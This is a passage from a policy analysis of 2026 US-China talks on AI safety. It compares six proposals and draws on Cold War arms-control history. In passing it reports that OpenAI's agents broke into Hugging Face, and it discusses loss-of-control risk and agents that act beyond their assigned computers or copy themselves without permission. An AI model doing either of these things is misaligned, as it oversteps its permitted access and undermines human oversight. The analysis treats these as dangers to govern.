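Some Republicans support the talks too, for other reasons. Senator Steve Daines praised the September summit for steadying relations but said the United States must keep leading in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Democrat Ron Wyden made the sharpest attack on the summit, accusing Trump of "giving away the store to China" on trade. Democrats who want an AI agreement may therefore still oppose the concessions Trump makes to get it. Democrats won control of Congress in November and from January could give CAISI more money and hold hearings, but they cannot make a president negotiate.

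The companies disagree as well. Roytburg reports that at the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways to verify them, and then a global alert system. The two governments have started with alerts, his last step. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has been less supportive of calls for restraint.

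Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from some of these rules, since rich companies with closed models can most easily meet heavy testing requirements. Anthropic's support also has a limit much like Bessent's. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, told a Politico forum that "you cannot do safety from second place".

Nobody seems to have published a poll that asks Americans about AI talks with China. The nearest evidence is a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in spring 2025. Eighty per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But about four in five also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so a president could cite the survey for or against a deal with Beijing. Voters have been clearer about data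 centres, and WGCU notes that voters of both parties opposed unchecked building in the midterm elections.

### Who decides in Beijing

In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, Global Times (2026) reports. In July he had raised the same concern but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Korea Times opinion column, connects this complaint to American blacklists and export controls. It adds that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

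He Lifeng leads the talks, and the commerce ministry announces them, but neither seems to have said which AI agreement China wants next. The foreign ministry has defended the UN's role and attacked calls for a slowdown. It has confirmed the incident channel but taken no public position on most of the other proposals. The internet regulator has written in detail about its fears of losing control of AI, but has not said whether it would share information with an American agency. The Chinese military, like the Pentagon, seems to have said nothing about the dialogue.

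In a September article, China's minister of state security warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that this matched what Xi's government thinks in private. A threat to the Party's rule would get Beijing's attention faster than a threat to humanity in general. However, Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks, calls it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing therefore wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it thinks it is behind. The ministry could respond by tightening control over Chinese companies without involving Washington.

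Chinese laboratories have more people working on these problems than they did at the time of the Geneva talks. Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the previous year. American officials would have partners for discussing methods but would get much less information about particular models.

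Much of the detailed Chinese thinking comes from scholars, and only they have proposed a military hotline for AI incidents or said how closely a person should supervise nuclear command software. Some scholars stay close to the official line. Wu Xinbo, dean of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that officials on both sides should now put the presidents' existing understandings into practice. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the same newspaper that Washington needed to deal with the friction it had caused over chips. In May, Fudan's centre for AI governance called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising (Fudan University (2026)). These views do not commit the government, but scholars at leading universities would be unlikely to propose ideas that officials had ruled out.

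### How chips, copying and the UN get into the talks

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. Loosening them was one of Xi's top requests that week, according to Roytburg. Each government can therefore say the AI talks are going well even though they exclude the subject that matters most to Beijing.

The rule of 16 November made that harder. It is a response to Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries because they cannot import them. An exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200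 chips. Running for a year at a third of their top speed, 750 H100s could perform roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ that California's law uses to identify the largest models. The rule therefore restricts access to far less computing power than the largest models require, though it exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those used by online shops.

The timing of the rule on remote access to advanced AI chips was provocative. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives its expected effective date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, treats that unusual wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether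 to issue it. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent is unlikely to undo a rule that his own department helped write.

Access to US chips may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. Chinese companies can buy the H200 under licence, but Udinmwen reports that Bessent described "a paucity of orders" as China builds its own chips. If Chinese companies no longer want the chips Washington is willing to sell, Washington would have to offer better ones, and it is moving away from doing so.

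The accusation of copying directly affects the proposal for testing models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of doing this on an "industrial scale", though it did not say that Beijing had approved it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Beijing calls such accusations groundless and has promised to retaliate if Washington targets Chinese AI companies. A tester sends a model thousands of questions and records the replies, which is also how a company would copy it. American developers would therefore have good reason to refuse Chinese testers that much access to a closed model, even if the two governments had signed an agreement. Testing open-weight models would avoid this problem because anyone can already download them.

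Beijing's preference for the UN is easier to work around. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while China backs two UN initiatives and its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of that organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", and China may feel some duty to make that case for its partners. The September texts avoided this dispute by leaving out the UN. That approach could work again for a short agreement between two countries, but not for red lines meant for the whole world.

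Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries extended their tariff truce only until 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that both sides may want to begin with something easy. An AI agreement would therefore compete with farm trade for the presidents' time.

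### Is September's result close to the limit?

Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told a panel that the limited results of September may already be near the most that current relations can accommodate, VOA reports. He reasons that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. In an article before the May summit, he argued that Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists or criminals misusing AI, according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026). If he is right, the proposals aimed at terrorists and criminals have less support in Beijing than its public documents suggest. He does not want the talks to stop, because he thinks they can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

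Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies went further in September, saying that few or no guardrails "likely suits both Trump and Xi just fine". In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation in Geneva, suspects that Beijing may see American worries as an opening to sell its own models around the world while the United States wrestles with the dangers. But he also sees reasons why China's attitude may differ from the one he encountered in 2024, including greater confidence in Chinese models and more open discussion of risk by the leadership.

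Former officials on the other side of the debate argue that even talks without a result serve American security. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, so she knows the risk of technology leaking to China. She said in July that talking is how Washington gets "visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Cutting off contact, she said, would also cut off the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument is hard for sceptics in Washington to dismiss because it does not depend on Beijing being sincere, but it would also confirm the suspicions of any Chinese official who thinks the talks are a trap.

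McGuire and Chu could both be right, because he is estimating how much the two governments can agree on and she is explaining why talking is worthwhile anyway. The two governments have published no new joint commitment on AI since September, which supports McGuire's view on joint texts. Events since then give less support to the idea that relations cannot bear any more strain. In Geneva, the dispute over chips took over the AI talks, but in Shenzhen, three days after a new chip rule, Xi still raised AI risks and asked for closer coordination.

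### The six proposals compared

The table ranks the proposals by how far both governments have supported them in official statements. Where support is roughly equal, it ranks them by how easily each government could check the other. "Unofficial talks" includes published proposals by scholars from both countries.

| Proposal | US official support | Chinese official support | Support in unofficial talks | Ease of checking | Main obstacle |
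|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notification | Strong: Washington proposed it | Strong in principle, with no details | Strong | Moderate: a victim can compare a notice with its own logs, but nobody sees a hidden incident | No agreed definition, and a notice looks like an admission of guilt |
| 2. Shared assessment of loss-of-control risk | Moderate: Bessent wants to exchange testing practices | Moderate: detailed domestic texts, no public answer to Bessent | Strong | Good for open-weight models, poor for closed ones | Fear that testing helps the rival |
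| 3. Action against AI-enabled biological weapons | Moderate: Bessent wants shared protocols, but US diplomats have resisted joint guidelines | Limited: domestic rules and warnings | Strong | Good for DNA orders, poor for models before release | Open-weight models, and accusations about laboratories |
| 4. Wider human control over military decisions | Moderate: Bessent says the presidents agreed | Limited: a general principle, and a firm pledge only on nuclear weapons | Strong on the principle, divided on definitions | Very poor | Both militaries want faster, more automated forces |
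| 5. Limits on AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure | Limited: Washington raised the subject but has offered no restraint of its own | Limited: older UN norms, nothing on AI | Moderate | Good for visible damage, very poor for hidden intrusions | Intrusions already in place, and Taiwan |
| 6. Joint red lines on AI systems | Limited: one announcement by Trump | Limited: general language on control | Strong among scientists | Moderate for released models, poor during training | Neither will slow down, and American companies would probably reach the lines first |

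Incident notification ranks first because it is the only proposal that both governments have put in writing. The other proposals differ little in the column on unofficial talks, where scholars can support an ambitious idea without having to persuade a general or a spy agency. David Edelman, an American who has spent seven years in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, discusses shared concern about both cyber and biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), but the two subjects fare quite differently once officials have to act.

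The order of the middle rows is much less certain. Loss of control is second mainly because Chinese regulators have written so much about it, and it would drop if Beijing clearly refused to exchange testing methods. Biology ranks above military decisions only because suppliers' screening of DNA orders can be tested. Someone who cared less about verification would rank human control of military decisions second, since the two presidents could quickly repeat the Lima sentence with a few words added.

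The proposal on cyberattacks would rank about third if it covered only criminals, which is the version the Treasury is best placed to handle. If it were a promise by the two governments about their own hackers, it might belong below its current fifth place.

Red lines are hard to rank because the term covers so many different proposals. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves without permission would have a better chance than any limit on what companies may train. Red lines rank last because nobody in Beijing has publicly adopted Trump's guardrails, and because an agreement that constrains developers would need the most verification. A published text from either government could quickly change that ranking.

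## Do narrow agreements lead to broader ones?

Incident notification has the firmest support in both capitals and requires the least of them. Many supporters hope it will make the harder proposals easier to agree on. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, for example, argues that direct talks between the two governments are worth having even if they start modestly. A sceptic could answer that a modest agreement might just as easily use up whatever willingness to cooperate exists. Political scientists have debated this since the 1950s, and the Cold War offers some test cases.

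### How a small agreement could grow

*The Uniting of Europe* (1958), by the American political scientist Ernst Haas, is the classic argument that narrow agreements lead to broader ones. Haas studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours had put two industries under a common authority in 1952. By 1958 the same six countries had a common market and a joint body for nuclear energy. Haas called the process spillover. Governments that cooperated in one industry ran into problems they could solve only by cooperating in others, and people who gained from the first arrangement pressed for the next. West Germany's Social Democrats voted against the coal and steel treaty in 1952 and for the common market in 1957.

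Haas later decided that he had expected too much of spillover. The six countries he studied were also allies, with common institutions that sought a larger role. The United States and China are not allies and have no such institutions. Still, a small agreement between rivals could grow in four ways.

- Officials learn to work together. An engineer at CAISI who has exchanged fifty routine messages with the Chinese internet regulator will find the fifty-first easier to interpret.
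- Experts build ways of checking and find out which ones work. Two laboratories that have made their scores agree on an open-weight model have a measuring tool that a later red line could use.
- The two sides settle on definitions. If they agree that an agent acting beyond its assigned computers counts as an incident, they have also half-written a rule against releasing such agents.
- Domestic supporters gain a stake. A hospital network that once received a useful warning from abroad would object if a politician tried to close the channel.

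### How it could prevent a larger one

A small agreement can also relieve the public pressure that produced it, or it can fail and leave officials determined not to try again, as with American resentment over the 2015 cyber deal.

Governments may also mistake an easy promise for a hard one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones they can easily keep. They were replying to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties with little threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than help, persuasion and clear rules. They compare this mistake to that of a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts after rehearsals are cut and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras have in fact switched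 to easier music.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent, and each gains by secretly raising its tariff after a deal. If each values the next period at 0.95 times the present one, a deal to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds as long as a country that cheats expects two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can support a cut of only about 37 per cent. Keeping the 5 per cent deal is therefore very little evidence of whether the two countries would keep a much deeper one.

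This applies mainly where each side gains by cheating. Where both simply want an arrangement to work, as with driving on the same side of the road, neither needs the threat of punishment to comply. An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods are mostly of this kind. Red lines on AI development are much closer to the tariff case, so even a channel that worked perfectly would be little evidence of whether either government would obey a red line.

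Shallow agreements can still be worthwhile, because they can grow where governments are willing to add enforcement. Downs and colleagues also found that trade rules and European integration deepened over the years, with stronger enforcement at each step. Under the older trade agreement, a country accused of breaking the rules could block retaliation, but the World Trade Organization made retaliation almost automatic. Washington and Beijing have so far avoided adding enforcement.

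### The test ban of 1963

The best-known first step is the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a later American study that tentatively linked the fallout to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

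The three governments stopped testing in late 1958 and began to negotiate a complete ban. They got stuck on underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on distant instruments. Washington wanted on-site inspections, but Moscow thought the inspectors would be spies. In September 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which needed no inspectors, but Moscow refused. By the end of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three inspections a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but neither moved further. Then in July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese,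 2003).

Moscow had turned down much the same bargain 22 months earlier, so the terms alone can't explain why the treaty succeeded. In between, the Cuban missile crisis brought both countries close to nuclear war. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that the crisis made Kennedy more devoted to arms control than any president he had known, according to the Nuclear Museum. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which was preparing to test its own bomb. Burr and Montford show that American officials hoped the treaty would put pressure on Beijing, and that the chief American negotiator thought Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China.

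The treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the open air but did not slow testing overall, based on the Arms Control Association's annual counts added up by decade.

| Period | American tests | Soviet tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1962 | 268 | 218 | 486 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| 1964–1973 | 389 | 174 | 563 |

The first decade includes a pause of almost three years, so the two countries' usual pace of testing had probably not risen. But they carried out 1,177 tests after 1963, more than twice as many as before. This was partly because Kennedy had won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his senior military commanders, for the treaty by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that once the fallout stopped, so did much of the public pressure for a complete ban. Diplomats did not finish negotiating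 one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

A complete nuclear test ban was unlikely in 1963 even without the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection on the first day of the Moscow talks, and the Joint Chiefs would have helped to defeat one in the Senate. The limited treaty hurt the chances of a complete ban afterwards, because people who had marched against fallout had less reason to keep protesting.

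Supporters credit the 1963 test ban with opening the way to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of 1972. It probably helped, and the NPT's preamble recalls the test ban's promise to seek an end to all testing. But the superpowers had stronger motives. Both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and Moscow worried most about West Germany. China's first test in 1964 made the danger hard to ignore. SALT had to wait until the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles and until satellites could count launchers.

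The broader agreements did not require much restraint either. Downs and colleagues point out that the 1972 deal froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. The second SALT agreement, of 1979, would have let the two sides' nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

### Nuclear safeguards

Inspections of civilian nuclear plants are a better example for the optimists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, wrote its first inspection rules in 1961, for small research reactors only. The Soviet Union opposed even these rules at first but began supporting them in 1963. Members then extended the rules to large reactors and later to plants that make or reprocess fuel. The NPT required its members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under inspection,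 and the agency had a standard agreement for that by the early 1970s.

In practice, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what a government had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples. More than 140 states have since brought it into force.

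The routine clearly mattered here. By 1991 the IAEA had trained inspectors, seals, cameras and methods of accounting for uranium, so governments could respond to Iraq by strengthening an existing system, which was far quicker than inventing one. However, the change still took a scandal, and until then the routine had given outsiders false confidence in Iraq.

The countries that pushed hardest for inspections also weren't the main ones inspected. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT accept IAEA visits voluntarily and largely on their own terms. China brought its own version of the Additional Protocol into force in 2002, before the other four, but it mainly covers China's nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons. For AI, the safeguards case therefore supports hopes of joint rules for third parties, such as DNA suppliers and criminals, much more than hopes of Americans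 inspecting a data centre in Shanghai.

### From Stockholm to the 1990 treaty

The European talks on conventional forces are the closest example of narrow agreements leading step by step to broader ones. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. Hosts could choose whether to invite observers. In Stockholm in September 1986, the same states lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and lengthened the notice to six weeks. They also agreed that each host would have to accept up to three inspections a year.

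American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. That December, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles and allow much more intrusive inspections. In November 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped each alliance at 20,000 tanks. The treaty's members destroyed more than 50,000 heavy weapons over the next five years.

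The sequence from notices to inspections to reductions is what the theory of spillover predicts, but Mikhail Gorbachev's policy explains it at least as well. He took power in March 1985 and sent the chief of his general staff to Stockholm in August 1986 to announce that Moscow would accept inspections. In December 1988 he promised to cut half a million troops without asking for anything in return. Meanwhile, NATO and Warsaw Pact negotiators in Vienna had been discussing troop cuts in central Europe since 1973. Despite their long practice at working together, they gave up in early 1989 without a treaty, and no leader in Moscow had wanted a deal until the talks were almost over.

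Downs and colleagues are reluctant to count the 1990 treaty as evidence that deep cuts need no enforcement, because the political system that would have kept those tanks soon collapsed. Stockholm's contribution was probably more modest. Inspectors and procedures were ready when Soviet policy changed, which saved time when time was short. But they could not keep Russia in the treaty once Moscow's policy changed back. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

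### The agreements nobody remembers

People remember the test ban, the safeguards and Stockholm because broader agreements followed them. Few people write books about first steps that led nowhere, so any list of famous cases makes narrow agreements look more likely to lead to broader ones than they are. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception that is well known even though its members never got inspectors. A fairer test is to look at what followed the narrow agreements that Washington and Beijing have made with each other.

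| Year | Agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Regular talks on safety at sea | Repeated interruptions |
| 1998 | A promise not to aim nuclear missiles at each other | No means of checking and no limits on the missiles |
| 2014 | Two memoranda on announcing military activities and on encounters at sea | Annexes in 2015 on encounters in the air and on crisis communications |
| 2015 | A promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking | A fall in reported break-ins, then accusations of cheating |
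| 2024 | The Lima pledge on nuclear decisions | No further joint text on AI for 18 months |

This list is short, and someone else might choose slightly different entries. Only the memoranda expanded, by one year's worth of annexes. None of the five led to a limit on what either country may build. The 1998 promise on missiles most resembles the Lima pledge, since both are single sentences about nuclear weapons that require neither country to give anything up and that no outsider can check.

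### Did Lima lead to anything in 2026?

If the Lima pledge had started a process, some follow-up should have appeared in 2025. Jake Sullivan found little interest among the incoming Trump team, and *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an Agence France-Presse report published by TAG24 in May 2026, says that little further cooperation had followed the pledge. The talks revived only after Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In early May, the week before the Beijing summit, an article in Tech Policy Press gave security worries about Mythos as the reason to start a new official dialogue, and American officials gave the Los Angeles Times much the same explanation. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and by late September the two governments had a dialogue and a plan for a channel.

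The Lima pledge may have helped a little with the one similar item, the agreement Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi reached to keep humans in military decisions. Even that link is doubtful, because no joint text supports his claim and Beijing was already using the phrase "under human control" a year before Lima.

Trade did more to bring about talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. By then Bessent and He Lifeng had a working relationship, a schedule of meetings and staff who knew how to agree on a text. New models and incidents gave both governments a reason to discuss AI, and they added it to a forum they already needed for tariffs. Haas would have recognised this as spillover, though it came from the tariff talks and not from the sentence on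 nuclear weapons.

### Is China's own record a better guide?

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. They issued no joint statement. The American side had hoped to learn more about China's growing arsenal, and a senior official complained of hearing nothing new.

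Eight months later, on 17 July 2024, China stopped the process. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan and said China would hold off on a new round of talks. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four sales, worth about $1 billion in total, that Washington had announced since the November meeting. A State Department spokesman responded that China's decision undermined strategic stability and raised the risk of an arms race.

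Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) notes that Lin also spoke of a damaged political atmosphere, and argues that Beijing had seen no sign that Washington would stop treating it as a strategic competitor. In March 2024 Chinese experts, led by a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, had met Americans for unofficial talks in Shanghai. One long-standing Chinese participant said afterwards that he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks such opinions very probably reached the leadership before it decided. He was also encouraged that the Chinese side in Shanghai had insisted on a session for young scholars who might one day be negotiators.

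Xi agreed to the Lima pledge four months after the suspension, so Beijing can evidently make a promise at the leader level while refusing to let officials meet about the same weapons. The two leaders could therefore agree on a statement about AI even if working meetings had been cancelled, and the statement would not show that working talks were going well.

This record seems a better guide to the next year or two than the Cold War, because it involves the same two governments and the same dispute over Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. The United States and the Soviet Union had no such dispute. American and Soviet leaders also agreed on little until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, and nothing in 2026 has frightened American and Chinese leaders that badly.

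The Cold War is still a useful guide to how the weaker side behaves. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, as quoted by Burr and Montford, that if he had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". China similarly cites its small arsenal as a reason to stay out of nuclear talks. Chinese AI companies are also behind American ones, though by months. If Beijing reasons as Moscow did, it will resist openness about its best models until it has nearly caught up, and Washington may lose interest at that point.

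The nuclear talks may also make China look less willing than it is, because Beijing would have had to reveal something and was offered little in return. China has accepted real limits elsewhere. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last test. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States. It has also received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both treaties apply to many countries, and no foreign inspector in China represents Washington alone. That may be part of why Beijing prefers the United Nations, and it suggests that a bilateral promise could be expanded more easily by adding countries than by adding American inspectors.

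### Which agreement should come first?

Most proponents would start by sharing information and leave limits until much later. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes a working group on a few threats that specialists can discuss technically and where the two governments' interests mostly align. The group would begin with easy exchanges of information and work up to real technical and political cooperation. Godek and Elmgren would also build their dialogue in phases. They argue that Washington and Beijing have sustained talks on shared risks when the scope was narrow, the meetings were regular and both governments found the talks of some practical use. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would start with how to test models for extreme risks. It sees an opening because Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Shanghai AI Laboratory's results resembled his own company's.

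ECFR suggests a similar sequence for nuclear weapons after the Shenzhen declaration. The United States, China and Russia would first agree to warn each other of missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two. China could then open a round-the-clock centre to match the American and Russian ones. Much later, each country might keep within 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the limit in the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026. China might accept that limit because it is unlikely to reach it, but this also makes the limit shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues mean.

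At the Security Council, Dario Amodei proposed nearly the reverse order, with the alert system last. His approach has the advantage of starting with a promise about conduct. But his example, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, repeats a promise both governments made by treaty decades ago, so agreeing to it would reveal no more about their intentions than the Lima agreement did.

Sceptics have rarely published their own sequence of steps, but their objections imply one. David Sacks complains that Washington cannot verify Chinese promises, which implies that verification should come before any promise that matters. The National Institute for Public Policy would presumably add a plan for responding to violations, since it thinks Washington tends to overlook them. Bessent puts the American lead first. A sceptic could therefore accept talks for what they reveal about China, as Chris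 McGuire does, and still refuse to treat them as a first step towards limits.

Both sequences put an exchange of testing methods early, which proponents see as a shared activity and sceptics see as research into verification. The sequences diverge when someone proposes the first real limit. Proponents expect habits and trust to lead the two governments to accept it, but the historical cases suggest that it usually takes a scare or a change of leadership as well. Small agreements are still worth making because they establish procedures that governments would otherwise have to improvise after a scare.

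Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP in May that keeping chip exports for separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. Washington has broadly done this, and it probably helps the two sides reach small agreements at the start. But it also removes from the talks the concession that Beijing would most want in exchange for a limit, which may make larger agreements harder to reach.

### Signs to watch

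The signs below are more informative than official descriptions of the talks as constructive or successful, because both governments use such words whatever happens. Outsiders could observe most of these signs.

| Question | Progress | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| When do officials meet? | On fixed dates, including months with no summit | Only in the weeks before the presidents meet |
| Who attends? | Testers from CAISI and Chinese laboratories, and the same people each time | Trade officials alone, with new faces each round |
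| Does the channel work? | Named offices, test messages, a first question about a minor incident | No announcement that it has opened |
| What do the texts contain? | One jointly worded text with a definition in it | Two readouts that repeat September's phrases |
| Does anyone give something up? | A company delays a release or an agency changes its rules because of the agreement | Promises to keep doing what both already do |
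| What happens after a quarrel? | The next meeting takes place | Beijing or Washington postpones it |

Little had changed on these measures by early December. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides were still establishing the channel. There is no public sign that the round due in November took place. A few weeks without news means little with a summit coming, but if there were still no date for a next round by the spring, it would be reasonable to conclude that the dialogue had stalled.

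The last row of the table is the most telling because an emergency channel has to work when relations are bad. Relations survived November's chip rule, but a large American arms sale to Taiwan would be a much harder test. China ended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over a sale worth far less than a single warship, but no trade agreement depended on those talks. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, Beijing would have to decide whether to suspend both or drop AI and keep negotiating over tariffs and soybeans.
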